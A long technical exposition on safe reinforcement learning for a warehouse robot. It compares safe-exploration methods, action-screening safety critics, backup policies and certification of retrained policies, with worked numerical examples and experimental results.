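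$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{reach home} \mid S_T, \pi_r)\big] \ge p,$$

where $S_T$ is the state at the time of the recall. The average also runs over all the environments that the agent considers possible, and the same return policy has to serve for all of them. Suppose two ramps lead back up and one of them, nobody knows which, would collapse under the robot. There is a way home in either case, but the robot has only an even chance of picking it.

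Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of safe states or actions can't replace this condition, because risk depends on how often a policy takes an action. Suppose the robot must have at least a 95% chance of getting home, and each crossing of a worn floor panel has a 1% chance of stranding it. A single crossing meets the requirement, but after 50 crossings the chance of getting home is only about 61%.

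Deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for all large problems. The method therefore uses a stricter condition, which subtracts a penalty from the chance of returning wherever the result of an action is uncertain. Every policy that meets the stricter condition is safe, but it may also rule out some safe exploration. The agent must also be able to learn about an action before taking it, which is possible only if what it learns in one place applies to others.

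Gaussian processes make it possible to extend exploration to behaviour not yet known to be safe. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, keeps a set of settings that it can show to be safe, tries settings from that set, and uses the results to enlarge it. In 2016 Matteo Turchetta and colleagues extended the idea to Markov decision processes, where a robot can't jump directly to the place it needs to measure, so it needs a safe path there and back.

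On a slippery floor, the robot may also end up somewhere it didn't steer towards. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) limit the danger of each state instead of the expected total danger over an episode, and assume that the robot knows how likely each slip is. The robot heads for a new state only if every state it might slip into along the way is safe and allows it to return.

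To find the states the robot can return from, their algorithm keeps only those with an action that may bring it closer to its known safe area and can't take it outside the states under consideration. It repeats this step until nothing changes. From the states that remain, the robot can get back with probability 1, however often it slips on the way.

In 80 simulated trials on terrain with hidden hazards, the algorithm reached the goal every time without entering an unsafe state, although the intended move happened only 35% of the time. An earlier method, which does not account for unintended moves, entered an unsafe state in 65% of trials, even with a modification that made it check its next intended step and replan.

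### Policies that are safe under every plausible model

SafeOpt and its successors work well for controllers with a handful of settings, but a neural network that steers by camera may have hundreds of thousands. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) therefore models how the environment responds to actions instead of how cost depends on the settings. Data from an hour in a busy aisle then helps evaluate every policy that would use that aisle.

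Their algorithm, ActSafe, assumes that the next state is $f(s_t, a_t)$ plus random noise, where $f$ is unknown. A Gaussian process gives a confidence band for $f$, and every function inside the band is a plausible model of the environment. In the practical form of the algorithm, a policy counts as safe if

$$\max_{f\,\in\,\mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d,$$

where $\mathcal{F}_n$ is the set of plausible models at episode $n$. As with OptPess-LP in finite environments, the policy's true expected cost can't be above this maximum if the true environment is in the set.

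The version in the proofs is closer to the loading bay example. It starts from a policy already known to be safe, takes that policy's highest plausible cost, and adds an amount that depends on how differently a new policy would act in the same situations. If the total is at most $d$, the new policy joins the safe set.

In its first phase, ActSafe ignores reward. Among the safe policies, it runs the one with the largest

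$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\right],$$

the model's total uncertainty along the path. It predicts that path with whichever plausible model makes the total largest. The resulting data rule out some of the models, which can lower the highest plausible cost of other policies and let more of them pass. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to pursuing reward within the enlarged safe set.

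In their paper on ActSafe, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs keeps its expected cost within the limit. If the first phase is long enough, the final policy is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that a given number of expansions could have reached. The length the proof requires grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the number of steps in an episode. Doubling the robot's decisions per shift from 200 to 400 would therefore require at least 64 times as many exploratory shifts.

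In practice, no one can check every plausible model. For problems with camera images, ActSafe trains several neural networks to predict what will happen and adds a multiple of their disagreement to the cost of each step. With a suitable multiple, the estimated cost is pessimistic, but As and colleagues choose the multiple by tuning.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a finite number of complete models at random and require the policy to meet a slightly stricter safety limit in each. With enough samples, at least one model is very probably close to the true environment everywhere, and the stricter limit makes up for the remaining difference. They can therefore prove safety in every episode for their algorithm, SBSRL, without considering the worst case over infinitely many models.

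The number of samples needed can be very large, though. If a single sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being close enough, the operator needs about three million samples to be 95% confident that at least one is. How close a sample has to be also depends on the length of the episode. For a robot with 200 decisions per shift, four state variables, a cost of at most 1 unit per step and a certified slack of 2, the formula allows an error of only 1/40,000 of the noise in a single step. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their experiments with Gaussian processes and five networks in the others. They also used a faster sampling method that their proof doesn't cover.

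### Safety in the experiments

Both groups tested their algorithms on two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. ActSafe incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version of ActSafe that used the average model instead of the worst plausible one broke the constraints, as did an algorithm that explored without regard to safety, though both ended with more reward than ActSafe. SBSRL also stayed safe throughout and came close to the best possible reward.

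As and colleagues then trained policies with 750,000 parameters for simulated robots that steer by camera. In episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost limit of 25, ActSafe's costs were well below those of three other algorithms, although one of these, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. But the limit did not apply during the first 200,000 steps, which all the algorithms used to calibrate their models or policies. This was 4% of the training, but for the warehouse robot it would be 1,000 shifts without a limit. As and colleagues liken this period to collecting data under supervision. They also tried replacing it with training in a simulator and then changing the environment. ActSafe did not always adapt safely to the change when they removed its pessimism and the optimiser that keeps it away from the limit.

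Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind a barrier of tyres while keeping the energy lost in collisions within a limit. They first collected 25,000 steps of data with a safe but mediocre policy, about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps per second. Over the next 75 episodes, SBSRL earned more reward than that policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used only the average prediction lost more energy in collisions. They ran the experiment only three times, so it provides little evidence about rare accidents. The proof of safety also doesn't cover the neural-network version.

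### Expand first or pursue reward at once

A learner that pursues reward from the start can get stuck in its initial safe set. In the earlier example of the quieter warehouse, suppose the robot delivers 20 bins on its baseline route, 18 at 2 metres into the bay, where it has to slow down, and 25 at 3.5 metres, where a short cut opens up. At first, only settings up to 2 metres are known to be safe. The baseline delivers the most bins of these, so a learner that always runs the best policy known to be safe stays on the baseline and never reaches the short cut.

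Optimism about reward doesn't necessarily help. If the operator already knows how many bins each safe route delivers, a trip at 2 metres would add no information about reward. It would reveal the cost at 2 metres, though, which would extend the safe set to 3.25 metres, and one more trip would extend it to 3.75. The learner never makes these two slightly worse trips, so it misses the short cut. OptPess-LP avoids this problem in finite environments because its reward bonus also accounts for uncertainty about cost.

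As and colleagues found the same problem in three navigation tasks where the robot received little or no reward until it was near its goal. ActSafe did much better than a version that pursued reward from the start, and broke the safety limit only once. On a similar version of the cart task, the limit even helped. ActSafe found a good policy after a million exploratory steps, while an algorithm that explored without a limit needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute this to the smaller area ActSafe had to explore.

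But expanding first can waste data on regions that don't matter. Suppose the warehouse has a cold store where the robot never has anything to collect. ActSafe would still explore it, because its first phase aims to reduce any uncertainty it safely can.

SBSRL pursues reward in every episode but requires the path to contain a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the highest estimated reward meets this requirement, the learner runs it. Otherwise, the learner gives up some reward for information. Exploration ends when no safe policy meets the requirement any more. On the pendulum task, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes first. Vignola and colleagues set the minimum by hand. When they set it too high, soon no policy could meet it and the learner pursued only reward, while setting it too low made learning take longer.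 SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, instead combines reward and uncertainty in a single objective.

Shinde and colleagues use the goal to decide where to expand. Their algorithm, Safe Stochastic Explorer, looks for states that may be safe and seem closest to the goal. It then takes measurements in nearby safe states where the results could show whether the robot can safely go further. The robot would not explore the cold store unless it lay on the way to the packing stations. This approach depends on a good guess about which direction is promising, and in their tests they based that guess only on the distance to the goal.

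The pendulum result is consistent with the navigation results. The pendulum's reward changes with every movement, so it can guide a learner from the start. In the navigation tasks, there was often no reward signal to follow until the robot was almost at its goal. The loading bay is more like the navigation tasks, because an operator can't learn from changes to the outer route that the robot could deliver the 30 bins by going through the bay. An operator who suspects such a short cut should therefore extend exploration towards it first, and leave the cold store alone.

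### How a wrong assumption shows in the data

Suppose the cost in the quieter warehouse rises by 5 units per metre instead of the assumed 4. The robot goes straight to 2 metres, the edge of what the rule allows, and finds a cost of 12. The measurement shows that the assumption was wrong, but only after the robot has exceeded the limit.

Shorter steps would have given a warning. At 1 metre, a slope of 4 allows a cost of at most 6, but the robot would have measured 7, which is well below the limit but disproves the assumption. An operator who goes only half as far as the rule permits needs more trials but can catch many such errors in time.

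A Gaussian process's confidence band can be narrow even where its predictions are wrong. The usual formula for $\sigma(x)$ depends on where the robot took its measurements but not on the values it measured. A surprisingly high cost therefore shifts the mean but leaves the band as narrow as if the prediction had been correct. The band widens only if someone re-estimates the kernel or the noise.

The operator should record the predicted band before each trial and count how often the result falls outside it. If the errors are normally distributed, a band of two standard deviations that allows for measurement noise should miss about 5 of 100 independent results. Fifteen misses would be very unlikely by chance and a good reason to stop expanding the safe set and widen the bands. The check is most useful at the edge of the safe set, because predictions can be accurate along the outer route and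 still be wrong in the bay.

Estimating the length scale from baseline data has a similar weakness. The cost may vary little along an empty outer wall, which suggests a long length scale, but rise steeply beside the forklifts. When Shinde and colleagues tested their method in continuous environments, it reached the goal in about 70% of 425 runs and became unsafe in about 7%. They blame the failures mainly on poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process.

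Some costs aren't smooth. A robot pushing a bottle does no damage until it touches the bottle, which may be tipping over a moment later. In simulations with objects that looked alike but differed in weight and balance, Shinde and colleagues added a cost for coming close to an object, so the cost started to rise before contact. Engineers could do the same for a pallet, but it wouldn't help with a hazard nobody had thought of.

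Assumptions can also be too cautious, so that the safe set stops growing before the robot can reach its goal. About 23% of the same 425 runs ended with the robot neither at its goal nor in an unsafe state. A variant lowered $\beta$ slightly whenever the robot found nowhere new to go, down to a minimum of 1.45. With this variant, the share of runs that ended this way fell to about 2% and the success rate rose to 88%, but violations rose from about 7% to 10%. If the errors are normally distributed, a state that only just passes with $\beta = 1.45$ has about a 7% chance of being unsafe. That risk may be acceptable if the robot would only scrape a shelf, but not where people work, so the operator should decide in advance how far the algorithm may lower $\beta$.

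## Returning control to the safe policy during an episode

In the methods so far, the operator chooses a policy before each shift and lets it run to the end. The operator therefore had to assume that an untested shift would cost 50 units, so the first exploratory batch could include only one such shift in 21. If the baseline can take over partway through, the robot can explore in every shift and stop exploring while there is enough budget left for the baseline to finish safely.

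SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, can return control to the safe policy during an episode. An exploring policy proposes each action, and a safety critic screens it. A safety critic is a learned estimate of cost-to-go or of the probability of failure.

### The check before each action

SOOPER adds the cost of the episode so far, $C_t$, to the pessimistic cost-to-go of taking the proposed action and then following the baseline, $\bar Q(s_t,a_t)$. The robot takes the action if

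$$C_t + \bar Q(s_t, a_t) < d.$$

Otherwise the baseline takes over and keeps control until the end of the episode.

Suppose the robot has caused 3 units of damage when the exploring policy proposes a turn into the loading bay. The critic estimates that turning and then finishing under the baseline policy would cause another 5.5 units. The total would be 8.5, below the limit of 10, so the robot turns. On the way it clips a pallet, causing 2 units of damage and bringing the total to 5. The exploring policy now proposes to squeeze between two stacks. The critic estimates that doing this and then finishing under the baseline would cause another 6 units. The total would be 11, which exceeds the limit, so the baseline takes over.

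SOOPER predicts the cost with a learned model of the environment. To make the estimate pessimistic, it adds a penalty $\lambda\sigma$ at each predicted step, where $\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty about that step. With a large enough $\lambda$, the estimate is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible model, so SOOPER can skip the search for that model, which ActSafe's safety condition requires.

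The value of $\lambda$ in the proof is very large. For example, a problem might have four state variables, costs of at most 1 unit per step, a confidence band of two standard deviations and a discount factor of 0.99. A model uncertainty of only 1% of the random noise, at a single step, would then add about 6 units to the estimate. This exceeds the robot's whole slack, so with this $\lambda$ the robot could leave its usual route only where its model was already extremely accurate.

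The discount factor gives later costs less weight. With a factor of 0.99 per decision, damage at the last of the robot's 200 decisions counts for about 14% of its actual size. An operator who cares equally about early and late damage should leave the costs undiscounted, as in the figures above, although the proof then doesn't apply directly.

### What the previous check protects

When the robot rejects the second action, the baseline takes over and the total is 8.5 units, not 11. The 5.5 units in the first check consisted of 2 for the turn and 3.5 for the baseline to finish from where the turn would lead. That finish is still available, so it adds 3.5 units to the 5 already used, giving the same total the robot approved one step earlier.

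The same argument covers every later step. The robot takes a proposed action only if it could then finish the shift with the baseline and stay within the limit, so it can always switch to the baseline if the next proposal fails this check. If the first proposal of a shift fails, the baseline runs the whole shift, which the operator already knows to be within the limit.

The argument is exact when each action has a predictable result. With chance involved, 3.5 is an average. Suppose the turn leaves the robot in a clear lane four times out of five, with 2 units still to come, and otherwise behind a moving forklift, with 9.5 to come. The expected totals are 7 and 14.5, which average 8.5. In the bad case the baseline takes over at 14.5. In the good case the robot has 3 units to spare, and the check lets it take another risk that raises the expected total to 9.9. The average over both cases is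 then

$$0.8\cdot 9.9 + 0.2\cdot 14.5 = 10.82,$$

which is above the limit, even though every action passed the check and every estimate was correct.

Wendl and colleagues state that in noisy environments, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. Their proof averages over the possible results of the last approved action, but it doesn't appear to account for a robot that explores further when lucky results leave room under the limit, while the excess cost from unlucky results remains. In practice, pessimistic estimates leave some margin for this. An operator can also remove the problem by counting against the limit the cost that each exploratory action is expected to add compared with switching to the baseline immediately.

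For the robot, the charges in one shift may total at most 4 units, its slack. If switching to the baseline before the turn would have given an expected total of 7, and the turn raises it to 8.5, the turn uses 1.5 of the 4 units and leaves 2.5. In the clear lane, the next risk would raise the expected total from 7 to 9.9, a charge of 2.9, so the robot has to decline it. Good and bad luck now average out, and the expected cost of a shift is at most $6+4=10$. With learned estimates, the charge has to combine a pessimistic estimate for the action with an optimistic one for the baseline, so that it is never too small.

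### Learning to avoid the switch

Between real episodes, SOOPER trains its exploring policy in the learned model. A simulated episode ends when the check would hand control to the baseline, and the policy receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the baseline's return from that point.

If the switch comes after 12 bins and the baseline would deliver at least 7 more, the simulated shift ends with a score of 19. A plan that passes every check and delivers 30 bins scores higher, so training favours it. The safety limit affects the simulation only through these early endings, so the constrained problem becomes an ordinary one that standard deep learning methods can handle. Some earlier methods left engineers to tune the reward at the switch. The policy would keep away from the bay altogether if they set it too low, and would have no reason to avoid the switch if it was too high.

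The training objective also includes a bonus proportional to the model's uncertainty. Data from an uncertain place may reveal a better route, and they lower the critic's uncertainty penalty. Suppose the robot reaches the middle of the bay with a cost of 3, a predicted cost-to-go of 4 and an uncertainty penalty of 4. The sum of 11 triggers the switch. Once trips to nearby places have reduced the penalty to 1, the sum is 8 and the robot can continue. The same bonus encourages both exploration and expansion, so SOOPER doesn't need a separate first phase like ActSafe's.

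Wendl and colleagues prove that regret over $N$ episodes grows at most as

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

up to constants, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the data from those episodes can reveal about the dynamics. There are two sources of regret. The policy trained in the model may be worse than the best one, and the check may interrupt even the best policy because the critic is too pessimistic. Both losses shrink as the model improves. The bound is useful only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, as it does for very smooth dynamics. Otherwise it grows at least as fast as $N$, and the average loss per episode need not fall.

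The proof also requires the baseline to be at least as safe as the best policy from every state, not only from the dock. Otherwise, the learner can approach only the best policy among those that always leave room for the baseline to finish the episode. Finally, the baseline must choose randomly and give every action some probability, so a baseline that never turns into the loading bay doesn't qualify. The proof requires this because the learner never observes the result of an action that the check blocks, and has to learn it from the baseline's random actions in the same state.

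### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues trained cautious baselines in simulators whose physics differed from the test environment, then continued learning in the test environment. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also switches to a backup policy, and with two common constrained learning methods that have no safety guarantee during training. They used five tasks, ran each experiment five times, and estimated costs and rewards from batches of 128 episodes. SOOPER kept its measured average cost within the limit throughout learning on all five tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the limit.

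In an offline-to-online experiment, the baseline policy came from two million recorded steps of a navigation task, with no simulator. All the algorithms started from this baseline, and SOOPER earned more reward than the others while staying within the safety limit. It also learned to swing up a pole on a cart from sets of three small greyscale images, and came close to the best possible reward.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car with delays in both steering and position measurements, on a task like the one in SBSRL's test. The baseline came from a physics simulator. Over five runs on the real car, SOOPER roughly doubled the baseline's reward while its measured costs stayed within the limit. This is good evidence that the method can work with neural networks and real delays. But even if runs are independent, five without a violation can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a 45%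 chance of a violation in each run. As in ActSafe, the uncertainty estimates come from the disagreement between several networks, which isn't guaranteed to be large where the predictions are wrong.

### A threshold for each action

SAILR, which Nolan Wagener and colleagues published in 2021, screens actions by their cost advantage. This is the expected cost of taking the action and then following the backup policy, minus the expected cost of following the backup policy straight away. If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the backup policy intervenes.

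The cost advantage is the same quantity as the charge in the account above, but a threshold limits each action separately. For 200 decisions and a slack of 4, a threshold of 0.02 units per decision keeps the total within the slack. The turn into the bay has an advantage of 1.5, so this threshold would rule it out even on a shift in which the robot had taken no other risk, while a single account for the whole shift would allow it. If the robot may explore at only four junctions, the threshold can rise to 1 unit, which is still too low to allow the turn.

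Small errors in the critic add up in the same way. If the critic's estimate of each advantage can be 0.02 units too low, a threshold of 0.02 allows 8 extra units per shift instead of 4, and the robot's expected cost could reach 14.

SAILR also ends training episodes when the backup policy intervenes. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR's guarantee for the final policy depends on interventions becoming rare, and that no formal conditions ensure this.

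### Screens that learn from failures

Some operators have no policy they know to be safe. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, assume only that the environment signals a catastrophic failure when one happens. They train a critic to estimate the probability of failure. The training raises the estimate for actions the current policy favours and lowers it for actions already in the data, so that unfamiliar actions are rated as riskier.

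Before each step, the algorithm draws up to 100 actions from the current policy and takes the least risky one that passes a threshold. If none passes, it takes the least risky one anyway. So if a robot has driven into a corner where every exit is dangerous, it still takes one of the exits.

The threshold depends on the recent failure rate. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 5% on the probability of failure and a recent rate of 3%, it is $0.01\cdot(0.05-0.03)=0.0002$. If the recent rate reaches the limit, the threshold falls to zero. In five simulated domains, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that a learner that starts without data has to fail a few times for the critic to learn what failure looks like.

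They also prove a bound on the probability of failure after each policy update, but it is informative only if updates are tiny. Suppose the new policy changes the average risk by at most 0.01 in any state, and each update is limited to a distance of 0.01 by a standard measure of distance between policies. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound's term for the policy change is then about 14, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

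Recovery RL, which Brijen Thananjeyan and colleagues published in 2021, adds a second policy trained to avoid failure. Its critic estimates

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the robot fails at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. When the estimate for a proposed action is too high, the recovery policy acts instead.

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea for robots that already have a policy learned from demonstrations. Its method, FARL, replaces the single estimate with a model that predicts the next few steps and the risk of failure at each. A recovery policy takes over for any step on which the predicted risk is too high, and control can return to the main policy at the next step. The model and the recovery policy stay fixed during online learning.

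FARL needs examples of failure beforehand. For three tasks on a real Franka robot arm, people guided the arm by remote control to record 40 to 80 examples each of successes, recoveries and failures, which took 30 to 60 minutes per task. This approach works when the failure is a ball rolling off a table, but nobody could record examples of the robot injuring a worker.

In simulation, Li and colleagues trained on four tasks for a million steps each. FARL had 43.6% fewer episodes with a failure than the same learner without a screen. On every task, it also had fewer than a version with Recovery RL's critic (879 compared with 1,687 in a soccer task, for example). But FARL still failed in 879 to 3,393 episodes per task, so it suits tasks where a failure takes up a few minutes of someone's time, not tasks where a failure causes lasting harm.

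FARL reduced failures by 73.1% on the real arm over 50 training episodes per task. The paper also reports an 11.3% improvement in performance, which matches FARL's average gain over its own starting scores. By the same calculation, the learner without a screen gained 15.0%, although it started lower on every task and finished lower on two of the three. The trials therefore give good evidence that the screen prevents failures, but little evidence that it helps the robot learn its task.

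### Choosing between two policies that may both be unsafe

*RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) also tracks the remaining budget, but neither of its two policies has to be safe. It uses a fixed guide policy trained offline and an online policy that learns from scratch. Early in an episode, both policies propose an action. The algorithm takes the guide's action if its estimated cost-to-go fits in the remaining budget and is at most a set margin above the estimate for the online action. Otherwise, it takes the online action if that fits. If neither fits, it takes the one with the lower estimate.

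Suppose 4 units of budget remain and the margin is 1 unit. If the estimates are 3 for the guide and 2.5 for the online policy, the guide acts. If the guide's estimate rises to 3.8, the online policy acts. If the estimates are 6 for the guide and 5 for the online policy, the online policy acts even though its action would exceed the budget. The guide takes part in fewer steps as training goes on, and eventually the online policy acts alone and unscreened.

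Both estimates assume that the online policy will control the rest of the episode. Passing the check therefore means only that the current online policy would probably stay within the budget from that point, not that a safe finish exists.

The guarantee is that the combined policy exceeds the limit by at most the online policy's own excess plus a term that grows with the margin, the critic's error and the number of steps on which the guide may act. In the main experiments, episodes had 75 steps, the limit was 30 and the margin was 1. Even with a perfect critic, the extra term at the start of training is 37.5 units, more than the entire limit.

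RBGA did better in simulation than this bound suggests. In three runs on each of four robotic-hand tasks, its costs stayed close to the limit and it earned more reward than six rival methods. Without the budget check, the learner took longer to meet the limit and earned no more reward. Yu and colleagues also had a real robotic hand grasp a cube, but the policy had finished training in simulation, so the trial didn't test exploration on hardware.

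### Backup sets

If engineers know how a robot moves, they can simulate its return to safety before each action instead of learning how risky that return would be. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, June 2026) presents such a method. It starts from a small base set of states in which a simple controller is certain to keep the system safe forever. For the warehouse robot, such a state might be standing still in a marked bay away from traffic. The larger backup set contains the states from which a backup policy can reach the base set within a fixed time without entering an unsafe state.

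If a proposed action would take the robot out of the backup set, a final layer of the exploring policy then replaces it with the nearest action that keeps the robot inside. For example, the robot may drive quickly down an aisle as long as it can still brake and turn off before the next crossing.

A better backup policy makes more states recoverable, so Yun and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning. The reward is $\beta^N$, with $\beta$ below 1, if the policy arrives safely in $N$ steps, and zero if it enters an unsafe state first. The trained policy doesn't have to be proven good, because any state from which it would crash in simulation stays outside the set of recoverable states.

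The method was tested on a simulated vehicle and a simulated quadrotor, each with a target path designed to lead outside the safe area. Neither broke a limit in 10,000 test episodes per task. The quadrotor had to fly a loop under a ceiling, and its trained backup policy could recover from 69% of the relevant states near the ceiling, compared with 36% for a hand-designed one. The average position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres because the quadrotor could safely fly closer to the ceiling.

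A policy trained behind a screen may depend on it completely. When Yun and colleagues removed the screen from the trained quadrotor policy, none of its episodes was safe. Training without the screen and adding it afterwards kept every episode safe, but tracking errors were 41–45% larger. The operator should therefore train with the same screen that will run in the warehouse, and leave it switched on.

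The proof assumes that the dynamics are known and contain no randomness. This is reasonable for the robot's own brakes but not for a forklift driver's behavior. The operator could use a backup set to make sure the robot can always stop, and a learned critic to estimate the remaining damage.

### How each guarantee treats critic error

The table compares the methods that have a formal result. An error bound in the last column is useful only if the operator can check it.

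| Method | What acts when the screen rejects an action | Formal result | Assumption about the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | The baseline, until the episode ends | Expected cost within the limit in every episode, apart from the problem with chance described above | With high probability, it never underestimates the cost of a baseline finish |
| Threshold on cost advantage | The backup policy | Total added cost at most the number of decisions times the threshold plus the error | It understates each advantage by no more than a known amount |
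| Conservative safety critic | Another action from the same policy | A bound on the probability of failure after each update | Overestimates tighten the bound, and underestimates loosen it |
| FARL | The recovery policy, for that step | Faster improvement in reward, with no bound on failures | It sorts safe actions from risky ones correctly |
| RBGA | The other policy, or whichever is cheaper | A bound on the added excess cost | Its error is below a fixed maximum for both proposed actions |
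| Backup set | The nearest permitted action | No unsafe state at any time | It has no critic, but the model must be exact |

Bharadhwaj and colleagues' bound on the probability of failure is especially sensitive to underestimates of the risk advantage by the critic. With a discount factor of 0.99, an average underestimate of 0.001 raises the bound by 0.1.

### Critics that are wrong where it matters

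If the critic's estimate is 2 units too low, the robot continues until the true expected total is almost 12. This error may not show up in the average over all recorded steps, because most of those steps are on the outer route. Training makes the problem worse by pushing the exploring policy toward high-reward actions that pass the check, and some dangerous actions pass only because the critic has misjudged them.

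The operator should therefore test the critic at each handover. The software can record how much damage the critic predicts if the baseline policy finishes the episode, then compare that with the damage that follows. Since the predictions are pessimistic, the actual damage should be lower on average. If the predictions average 3.5 units over 100 handovers but the actual damage averages 5, the operator should stop exploring until somebody has found the reason.

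The critic's overestimates of risk last longer than its underestimates because the robot never tries an action the critic rejects. A wrong rejection can therefore persist unless data from similar actions correct it. When the critic wrongly approves an action, the resulting damage gives it data to correct the mistake.

### Switches that come too late

A correct critic can still raise the alarm too late. In Recovery RL's formula, a failure that is certain to happen in $k$ steps has a value of $\gamma^k$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.2, the alarm comes at most 15 steps before the failure, because $0.9^{16}$ is about 0.19. A loaded robot that needs 20 steps to stop will crash. A model that looks only a few steps ahead has the same limitation. FARL's real robot made about five decisions per second, so a five-step forecast would cover one second.

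SOOPER's check assumes that the baseline can take over immediately after the proposed action, but delays between a command and its effect can postpone the handover. If the handover takes three more decisions, the critic's estimate has to include three more steps of the exploring policy.

Returning control to the safe policy too late causes damage in the first few steps after the handover. If the damage is spread over the rest of the shift, the safe policy itself is more likely to be the problem.

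### Baselines in unfamiliar places

The certified cost of 8 units applies only to shifts in which the baseline starts from the dock. If the baseline takes over in the middle of the loading bay, it may take the shortest path to the outer route, across the forklift lane. SOOPER's critic estimates the cost of letting the baseline finish the shift from there, but at first it has no data on the baseline in the bay, so the estimate depends entirely on the model and its uncertainty penalty.

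The warning sign is greater damage after handovers that happen farther from the usual route. The operator can check for this before exploration begins by closing the bay to traffic and starting the baseline just inside it, then farther in. These trials test the baseline as a fallback without also testing a new policy. Because they don't include forklifts, the operator should repeat them with light traffic and someone ready to stop the robot.

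A policy trained specifically to get out of dangerous situations may be a better fallback than the baseline. In all four of FARL's simulated tasks, replacing the trained recovery policy with a planner that used the learned model to search for safe actions increased the number of failure episodes. In the soccer task, the number rose from 879 to 2,023.

### Interventions that leave little new data

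Each handover under SOOPER's rule ends exploration for the rest of the shift. Suppose the way through the bay takes 30 decisions and the check rejects 10% of proposals at each one. About 35% of attempts get through the first ten decisions and only 4% get all the way through, so the robot would collect plenty of data on the entrance but few complete trips. If it hands over near the entrance every time, the shift log will be almost the same as the baseline's.

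Returning control after a single safe step, as FARL does, leaves more of the shift for exploration. But SOOPER's argument for a safe finish depends on the baseline keeping control after taking over. If the exploring policy gets control back, its next action has to pass a new check, and the luck problem from the clear-lane example can recur each time. The account of extra charges allows control to go back and forth because it limits their total over the whole shift.

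The log should record which policy chose each action, which action the exploring policy proposed, and the terms of the sum that triggered the switch. Otherwise someone analysing the data later may credit the exploring policy with a safe finish that the baseline produced.

The parts of the sum also show whether more data would help. Suppose the robot keeps handing control to the safe policy at the same pallet rack, with a cost so far of 5, a predicted remaining cost of 4 and an uncertainty penalty of 2. Without the penalty the sum would be 9, so more trips nearby could shrink the penalty and let the robot go further into the bay before it switches. If the predicted remaining cost is instead 5.8 and the penalty only 0.2, the critic already predicts with fairly high confidence that the next action would lead to too much cost. More trips to the same rack would cause damage and add very little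 information, so the robot needs a different route, a lower speed or a safer way out.

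## Retraining on the new data and redeploying in rounds

The robot has now collected records from the loading bay, but it still runs the old baseline with some exploration added. To benefit from the records, the operator has to train a new policy on them and check whether that policy is safe enough to replace the baseline.

### One round

A round is one cycle of deploying a policy, collecting data, retraining and checking the result:

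1. Deploy the baseline with as much exploration as the certified slack allows.
2. Collect a batch of shifts whose size the operator fixed in advance.
3. Retrain on all the records so far, which produces a candidate policy.
4. Certify the candidate on fresh data, meaning shifts that played no part in its training.
5. Replace the baseline if the candidate passes and delivers more bins. Otherwise keep the baseline.

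Step 4 needs fresh data because training favours policies whose costs happened to look low in the old data. Suppose training produces 20 versions of a policy, all with a true cost of 11, and the records give each version's cost with a standard error of 1. The lowest of the 20 estimates will typically be about 9.1, so the version that looks safest seems to meet the limit of 10, although none of the 20 does. In new shifts, its average cost will be close to 11.

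Fresh data on the candidate can only come from running it, and at first it can run in only one shift out of 21, like any untested policy. If its true cost is 8, certifying that it stays below 10 takes 937 candidate shifts, or almost 20,000 shifts in total at that rate. But the candidate can run more often as evidence comes in. After 60 candidate shifts with an average cost of 8, the upper bound on its cost is 15.9, and it can run in one shift out of four. After 235, the bound is 12, and it can run in one out of two. Certification then takes about 3,400 shifts in total, or about two months for twenty robots. This estimate ignores the correction for repeated checking, and the cost limit holds only in expectation before the random draw that decides which policy runs.

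A candidate that passes with a bound of exactly 10 has no certified slack, so running it in all ordinary shifts would leave no room for exploration in the next round. The operator should keep the old baseline. The robot can return to it whenever it needs to explore, though it will handle fewer bins, or it can keep running the new policy until more data bring the bound down.

### How many rounds, and how large

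Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, proposed counting how many different policies collect data during learning. An algorithm that collects $B$ samples in each of $I$ rounds uses $I$ policies and $I \times B$ samples. The fewer policies it needs, the higher its deployment efficiency. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm that learns from relatively few samples, changes its policy half a million to a million times on standard simulated tasks, which is too many policies for anyone to certify. Matsushima and colleagues argue that someone should validate each policy before it runs, because methods for safe learning often lose their guarantees when they use neural networks.

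The paper's own algorithm, BREMEN, trains several models of the environment on all the data so far. It then imitates the policy that collected the latest batch and improves the imitation through small updates inside those models. On four simulated walking and running robots, it learned successful policies from a random start in 5 to 10 rounds of 200,000 or 100,000 steps each. For the warehouse robot, 100,000 steps would take 500 shifts. BREMEN uses fewer rounds but needs more data, since SAC needed far fewer samples when it could update its policy continually. The experiments had no safety limit.

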